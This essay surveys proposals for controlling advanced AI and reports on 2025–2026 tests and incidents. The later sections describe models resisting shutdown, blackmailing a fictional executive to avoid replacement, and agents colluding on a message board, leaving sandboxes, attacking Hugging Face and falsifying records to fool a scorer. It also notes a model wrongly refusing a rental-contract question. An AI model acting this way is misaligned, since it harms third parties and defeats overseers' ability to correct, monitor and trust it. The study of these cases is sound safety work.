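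Yudkowsky and his colleagues doubt that developers will get the gradual progress this would require. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within about a year, AI in the board game Go went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. Irving draws a different warning from Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent learns moves that beat that opponent and then loses badly to strong players. An AI that trains against weak human judges might similarly get better at pleasing them and worse at the work.

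### Systems that are limited by design

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid building an AI that pursues goals. He and his colleagues describe a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. Another part uses all of those theories to answer questions. The system makes predictions but doesn't make plans of its own.

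Scientist AI could be used to check an ordinary AI agent. Suppose the agent proposes changing the settings of a chemical plant. Scientist AI assigns a 70% probability to a theory that the change is harmless, and 30% to a theory that it has a 20% chance of causing a leak. The overall risk is 0.3 × 20%, or 6%. If the plant's owners accept no more than 1%, the system blocks the change. Because it includes both theories in the calculation instead of only the likelier one, it can block an action even when harm is improbable.

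A company could easily turn such a predictor into an agent, though. The company could ask it which action would probably make the most money, take that action, report the result and ask again. Training might also produce a system that chooses its answers for their effects, since people can make a prediction come true by acting on it. And if agents make more money than predictors, companies will want to build agents. Scientist AI is therefore more convincing as a safeguard for other systems than as a replacement for them. It would have to be at least as good at foreseeing harm as the agents are at causing it.

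Another group of researchers wants mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio and Russell co-wrote, describes combining a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the model would describe how current flows, the safety statement might forbid overloading any line, and the proof would show that the AI's commands never overload one in the model. RESI, a new institute that includes cryptographers, argues that people need guarantees like these because tests can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them.

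AI has made the proofs much cheaper. *Import AI 478* (Clark, October 2026) described how Resolution's agents formalised a theorem about smoothing the sharp points of geometric shapes, writing about 600,000 lines for the proof checker Lean in roughly a week at an estimated cost of $135,000. Businesses are also interested in proofs about software. Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, a sponsor of Patel's podcast, says that such methods weren't worthwhile until coding agents made them easier to use.

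This is progress on one part of the control problem. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a simple program can check every line. People only have to understand the statement the AI has proved, so they can supervise an AI much more capable than they are. If proofs become easy to produce, they could help people remove many of the software flaws that an AI might use to get around its limits.

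But they don't supply the other two components. The grid could still fail if the model left out forest fires, even if the proof were sound. For an AI that talks to people, the model would have to describe how they think, and the safety statement would have to define harm, which Melo and colleagues concede nobody can yet do. Proving something about the software that runs a neural network also does little to establish what the network will do. Guaranteed safety is therefore most promising for narrow jobs with well-understood physics and least promising for a general assistant.

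LeCun proposes putting the limits in the AI's goal. His objective-driven design uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. Developers write some of the costs by hand, and the AI can't change them through learning. For example, a kitchen robot might have a cost of 1 for every minute it takes and 100 for carrying boiling water close to a child. A one-minute route past a child would have a total cost of 101 and a three-minute detour a total of 3, so the robot would take the detour. Language models instead learn their limits in training, and nothing forces them to check each answer against a list of costs.

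LeCun's design would make some of the AI's goals easier to inspect. But a planner searches for plans that score well on its objectives, including plans that score well only because its designers forgot to list a harm or its world model failed to predict one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write objectives that would make a powerful AI treat people well. Guaranteed safe AI has the same difficulty with defining harm.

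### Using AI to solve the problem

If none of these methods is good enough, the hope is that AI will find one that is, according to Patel's summary of his November interview with Christiano. Christiano expects that better grading and fixes for the loopholes AI exploits in training will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

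Paul Christiano used to be relatively optimistic about his method, iterated amplification, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In this method, a person works with several AI assistants on a problem too hard for her alone. Developers then train a new AI to do what the whole team did, and she repeats the process with copies of the new AI. Christiano said at the time that he might change his mind depending on whether AIs became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight.

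Combining several methods that are each unlikely to work would help most if they failed for different reasons, as with Sandberg's layers of defence. Developers would also have to know which method had worked before relying on it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might take over alignment research. People begin with an agent they have confirmed is not scheming, meaning it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This agent helps them gather evidence about the next, more capable agent. If the evidence is good enough, that agent joins the research and helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the work at each stage, and the process continues up to superintelligence.

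A scheming agent could sabotage this plan. The research might also fail to find a solution, but people would then at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, are more concerned that honest agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. Alignment research requires many judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as how much a model's honesty on a test reveals about its behaviour when it has real power.

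Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because experience eventually corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. If alignment researchers make a comparable mistake, they may discover it only after releasing a misaligned superintelligence.

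Combining the evidence is another of these hard judgements. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the risk is at least 1 in 20. Agents with the same training are more likely than human researchers to make the same assumptions, and they could produce far more studies than people could check for shared assumptions.

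AI mistakes may also be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike anything a person would do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model taking the test can read. Current models already make cruder errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

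Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over to research they can't. They could also use scalable oversight, though Bowkis and colleagues note that methods such as debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. Resolution is focusing on mathematical theory because AI can write proofs and a program can check them. This removes much of the guesswork about whether a result is correct, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes real AI systems.

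### What the companies plan to do

The leading companies have combined several of these ideas. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan to use AI to help people oversee training, and to monitor and restrict the finished system in case training has failed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now rely on some mixture of scalable oversight, close monitoring and "character training", which is meant to give a model generally good dispositions.

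To shape its model Claude's character, Anthropic mostly explains what good conduct involves and adds a few absolute rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on corrigibility. A corrigible model is easier to correct if its values turn out to be wrong, but a bad user or a careless company can also misuse it more easily. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's own judgement, so it depends on training having given the model good values.

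Both approaches assume that good behaviour in familiar situations will carry over to new ones. Irving recalls arguing about this with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well after developers scaled it up. Irving thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is too large to rely on this, because none of the training data comes from superintelligent systems.

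Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he was still very worried about future ones.

Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. But when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models are much better at applying a principle in an unfamiliar setting, but in 2026 Claude Fable refused to help Irving with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

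## The case for limits on use, on power or on building it

Developers can't yet be sure of an AI's goals, but people can decide what it can access. They could also refuse to build the most capable systems until somebody knows how to constrain them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, defend limits on access in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

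### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its surroundings. An AI that can write a flawless payment order has no power over a firm's money until somebody connects it to the firm's bank. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, mainly because of their technology. AI could add to human power in the same way, if people stay in charge of it.

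They think discussions of control concentrate too much on two methods, aligning the model and having a person approve everything it does. Alignment may fail, and constant approval removes most of the benefit of using AI. They would add methods from cybersecurity and from the engineering of dangerous machinery. A firm with £2 million in the bank might apply them like this to an AI that pays its invoices:

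| Measure | In the payments system | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The AI can pay only suppliers that a person has approved | Who can receive money |
| Fail-safe | The bank refuses anything above £10,000 a day | How much the firm can lose in a day |
| Monitoring | Software alerts a manager to unusual payments | How long an obvious fault lasts |
| Audit | An accountant checks a random tenth of payments every Friday | How long a subtle fault lasts |
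| Resilience | Staff can pay wages by hand from a separate account | How far a failure spreads |

Suppose the AI starts sending the daily maximum to a dishonest supplier on Monday, and the monitoring software misses it. By Friday the firm has lost £50,000 instead of £2 million. If the AI split that money into 20 payments, the accountant would have an 88% chance of checking at least one of them. If it made only one bad payment a week, she would have a 90% chance of missing each one, and the theft would continue for about ten weeks on average, but the cap would still keep the total to around £100,000.

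These limits can work without the firm knowing what the AI wants, but only if the AI cannot change the bank's software, fool the accountant or talk a manager into raising the cap. They therefore protect well against a careless AI and less well against one that is much better than people at hacking and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuasion, and they expect defenders to have AI too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that they infer too much from gradual change. AI's effects may well arrive slowly at first, but later systems could still be harder to control than earlier tools.

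### Would people keep the limits in place?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks competition will push people to hand over power to AI. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a company finds signs that its best AI is working against it. The company keeps using the AI anyway because a Chinese rival is close behind.

The payments firm could face a milder form of this pressure. Suppose removing the daily cap would let it pay suppliers early and earn £500,000 a year in discounts, but would add a 2% yearly chance of losing the whole £2 million. The firm's expected loss is £40,000 a year, so it removes the cap. If the same failure would also cost other businesses £100 million, the expected loss to everyone is about £2 million a year. The firm has no financial reason to consider most of that loss, and a competitor that kept its cap would have higher costs.

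Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be worth using. A company would try an AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with worse safety records have tended to fall behind. They want regulators to step in when the harm falls on outsiders, as regulators do with other products.

This is a good reply where failures are visible and a regulator has authority over all the competitors. It doesn't help much with an AI that behaves well during a trial because it is waiting for more power. Competition between the United States and China is also harder to regulate than competition between two car companies.

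In a joint statement in November 2025, the two sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not be in charge of critical systems, and that transparency, audits and incident reporting were worthwhile. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

That last point matters because most of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures apply when an organisation puts AI to use. When an AI company uses an unreleased model for its own research, the user that has to be cautious is also the business that gains most from moving fast.

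### Calls not to build it yet

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for superintelligence not to be built for now, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% support for the proposal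 and 5% for the status quo. Campaigners' polls deserve some caution, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The ban would apply only to superintelligence, so a system that met LEAP's definition of AGI would remain legal. The signatories didn't specify how close to superintelligence a company could get, or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Researchers such as Yudkowsky and Pope disagree so much that the ban could last a very long time.

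Paul Christiano's proposal is narrower. He told Patel in November 2026 that AI companies should pause work on better methods of building AI until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that a company may need to stop partway through an intelligence explosion because its models are becoming dangerous. If China has already stolen a copy, stopping would give China the lead, so the company would be under great pressure to continue. Christiano also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.

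The companies' security appears to fall well short of what he wants. In August the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached SL3, a standard of protection against cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees. Neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. The group thought the models themselves might be better protected against theft, but a foreign intelligence service would be a more capable thief than a criminal gang.

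The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. Research for the plan led the group to change its forecasting model, which had assumed that software improvements took effect immediately. In the new version, a company has to train another AI to benefit from them. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets the group estimate what would happen if governments reduced the computing power available for AI development. For example, a training run that takes three months on all of a company's chips would take six months on half of them.

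### What a pause would have to measure

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to limit, because advanced chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. But a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. If companies learned to do twice as much with each chip every year, a rule that cut their chips to a quarter would lose its effect in two years. That is a reason to restrict better methods too, as Christiano proposes, but inspectors can't detect a new method that exists only as an idea in one researcher's head.

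Regulators could instead limit what the finished AI can do. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* are of this kind, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin reports that the two men suggest perplexity as a common measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

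(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/8 would score 8, and a better one that gave each word 1/4 would score 4. The score is easy to calculate and hard to fake on new text, but it reflects little of the improvement made after pretraining. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned, through reinforcement learning, to work for a week without help. OpenAI's leaders say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they have not said where to set it. People's ability to monitor models is more closely related to the danger than the score is, but it is harder to quantify.

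A third option is to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Dario Amodei suggested on 30 November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If the first generation took six months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, four generations would take about 11 months. With a 90-day wait between generations, they would take about 20 months, and after that no company could produce more than about four a year, however fast its AI worked.

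The wait gives people time to test each model, but it doesn't limit how much more capable the next one is. A company might respond by making fewer, larger jumps in capability. Regulators would also have to define what counts as a new model, since developers can keep improving an old one.

### Who would check, and who would enforce it

In September, Amodei proposed a way to check compliance in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As a first step, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since started working with such evaluators.

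*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and deploying leading models. That seems right for a company that admits the auditors, but it is much less certain for a secret government project, because inspectors would first have to find the chips.

Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei now wants Congress to consider giving the government authority to block training runs or releases. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would check that companies followed the rules and what would happen if they didn't.

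In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry lead at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't.

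Both are right that Anthropic has an interest in the rules. A law could deal with much of Sacks's objection by applying only to companies that spend enormous sums on training. It would not cover small models, which VandeHei and Allen note can also be dangerous when anyone can download and customise them. But few people expect the first superintelligence to come from a start-up's small model.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

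In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower AI progress but rejects a pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. If the United States paused alone and China carried on at its usual speed, China would catch up in about seven months. A longer pause would require China's agreement or a way to slow China down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's argument that the United States can slow China down and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. Amodei also wants safety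 talks with China and welcomed the White House's moves towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

Christiano puts security first because the seven-month lead is less useful if China can steal the leading model. His pause would have a real downside if Chinese researchers kept improving their own methods in the meantime. But it would leave the companies able to slow down later, when slowing down might matter more.

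Lost benefits are the other main objection. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, which is far more than anyone expects at first, a two-year delay would result in 120 million deaths, or 1.5% of a world population of about eight billion. By this rough calculation, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points.

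The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour waiting, and the other benefits of AI, which would favour going ahead. Its main weakness is that it assumes a delay would lower the risk. If researchers learned nothing useful during the delay, or if less careful developers took the lead, people would lose the benefits without being any safer.

In 2023, when there were early calls for a pause, Amodei thought models were too weak for alignment research on them to be of much use, and he compared it to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about convincing but mistaken research applies here too, since a pause would help only if researchers could tell good safety evidence from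 bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands will fail as it becomes cheaper to build, and will meanwhile concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. They would rather work on resilience, for instance by fixing software flaws and strengthening defences against disease. These measures would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. But resilience would help against a superintelligence only if people could still recover from its first attack.

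### What governments and companies have agreed

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal calls for companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation. It also calls for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa were among the countries represented, but the United States and China were not.

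Eight days later, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. The industry is also divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. A day later, as endorsements came in, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, with Sakana AI no longer listed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both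 lists.

The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They agreed to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents and to a common framework for evaluating advanced models.

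The promise to shut models down is the most relevant to the control problem, but it covers only operations within the developer's control. A company can't switch off a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves a developer room to refuse an evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so companies that keep every promise would still face major competitors that made none. The versions published by France and the Netherlands list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but neither creates an international body to do it. Canada's version omits the word.

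At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's call to action mostly concerned investment in AI capacity in the Global South, but Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants also wanted an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control.

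A week later, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Some companies have slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused training of its strongest models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. But the United States, where the leading companies are based, had passed no new law on the subject by the start of December. If UN members met Guterres's deadline, their framework would be ready in November 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that companies may have a Superhuman AI Researcher by then.

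## What tests and incidents show about constraining current AI

Much of the debate about controlling AI concerns systems that don't exist yet. But since 2025 researchers have tested whether existing models follow instructions and allow themselves to be shut down, and in 2026 AI agents at several organisations bypassed their restrictions without being asked to.

### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch it off. Palisade counted the run as resistance if the model managed to answer more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs with an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without one.

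Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was asked both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they added that shutdown took priority even if some problems remained, the OpenAI models they tested complied every time.

Their reply explains much of the original result but is only partly reassuring, because workplace instructions often conflict too. An AI that resolves such a conflict by finishing its task would behave much like Russell's coffee robot, even without any fear of being switched off.

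Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including some with clearer instructions. The wording greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown, but some still resisted at times. In one condition, xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future ones will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim only weakly supports the second, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish some math problems has been given no reason to think much is at stake. Obedience in the same test is equally weak evidence of how an AI with something important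 to gain would behave.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, tested whether 16 models from several developers would act harmfully while handling email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions against such behaviour made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

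The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The study does show that the problem wasn't limited to one company's training.

It also showed why such tests are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The obvious explanation is that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

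Newer models have improved in these scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, described almost no blackmail. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than earlier models to write that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some settings. Part of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests, though probably not all of it.

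### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, other approaches would fail. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents.

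Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks discussed on this message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

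*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had turned off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

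Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. That figure is alarming, but it covers only agents that had already found a board devoted largely to cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

Investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a deadline.

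The whole effort rested on a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the agents' transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the many agents that had worked out their flags within hours could have got full marks by handing them in. Some agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

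Some of this matches Omohundro's prediction that capable AI will gather resources. Agents collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group later, even when these didn't help with their own tasks. His prediction of self-preservation fits less well, because several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others.

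Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This is a real case of the difficulty with the invoice system, because rewards for good results also strengthened an unwanted way of getting them.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't", and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI reasonably sees this as a sign that some ethical limits still held. But the refusals gave Hugging Face little protection, since the other agents could continue and share whatever they found.

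The investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the two questions that matter most for predicting what a more capable system would do.

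### Safeguards that were not switched on

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board on a rebuilt system |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
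| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the Hugging Face attack |

The managers who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. During these tests, OpenAI also wasn't using its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

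This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards can constrain current models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It is also evidence that a leading company may fail to use them where they are most needed. OpenAI's figures also benefit from hindsight, because during its review it improved its monitoring to catch behaviour it already knew about. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents cooperate. If seven agents had been willing to attack instead of 700, one of them might still have found a way in and told the rest.

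OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra uses the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and adds that it "might be the last one we get". The attack was fairly easy to reconstruct because the agents discussed their plans in readable text and their activity was heavy enough to bring down one of OpenAI's own systems. A more capable group of agents might leave far fewer traces.

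### Incidents elsewhere

Other organisations besides OpenAI have lost control of their agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, also reported an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says its agents "took sustained action against real people" during a hacking test with internet access. The institute paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

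In a separate case, AISI accidentally gave a model a hacking task that it couldn't solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it used an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. It did no damage. Impossible tasks played a part both here and at OpenAI, which suggests a specific weakness that developers can work on. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky alternatives.

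By late summer METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' wishes, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not isolated, but we can't tell from this count how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

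### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, a level at which the company's own rules required a pause.

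OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new requirement to monitor any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the company trains it with reinforcement learning or evaluates it using software tools. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the training or evaluation.

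A month later the new arrangements partly failed. On 20 September a research model was training on a task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in its network restrictions, reached the real internet and consulted a public chatbot about its research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

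The model did little harm, but the incident undermined OpenAI's case that its training was safe. That case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the company's report, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. In those incidents, agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, though they apparently disclosed nothing secret, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

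The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use.

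OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

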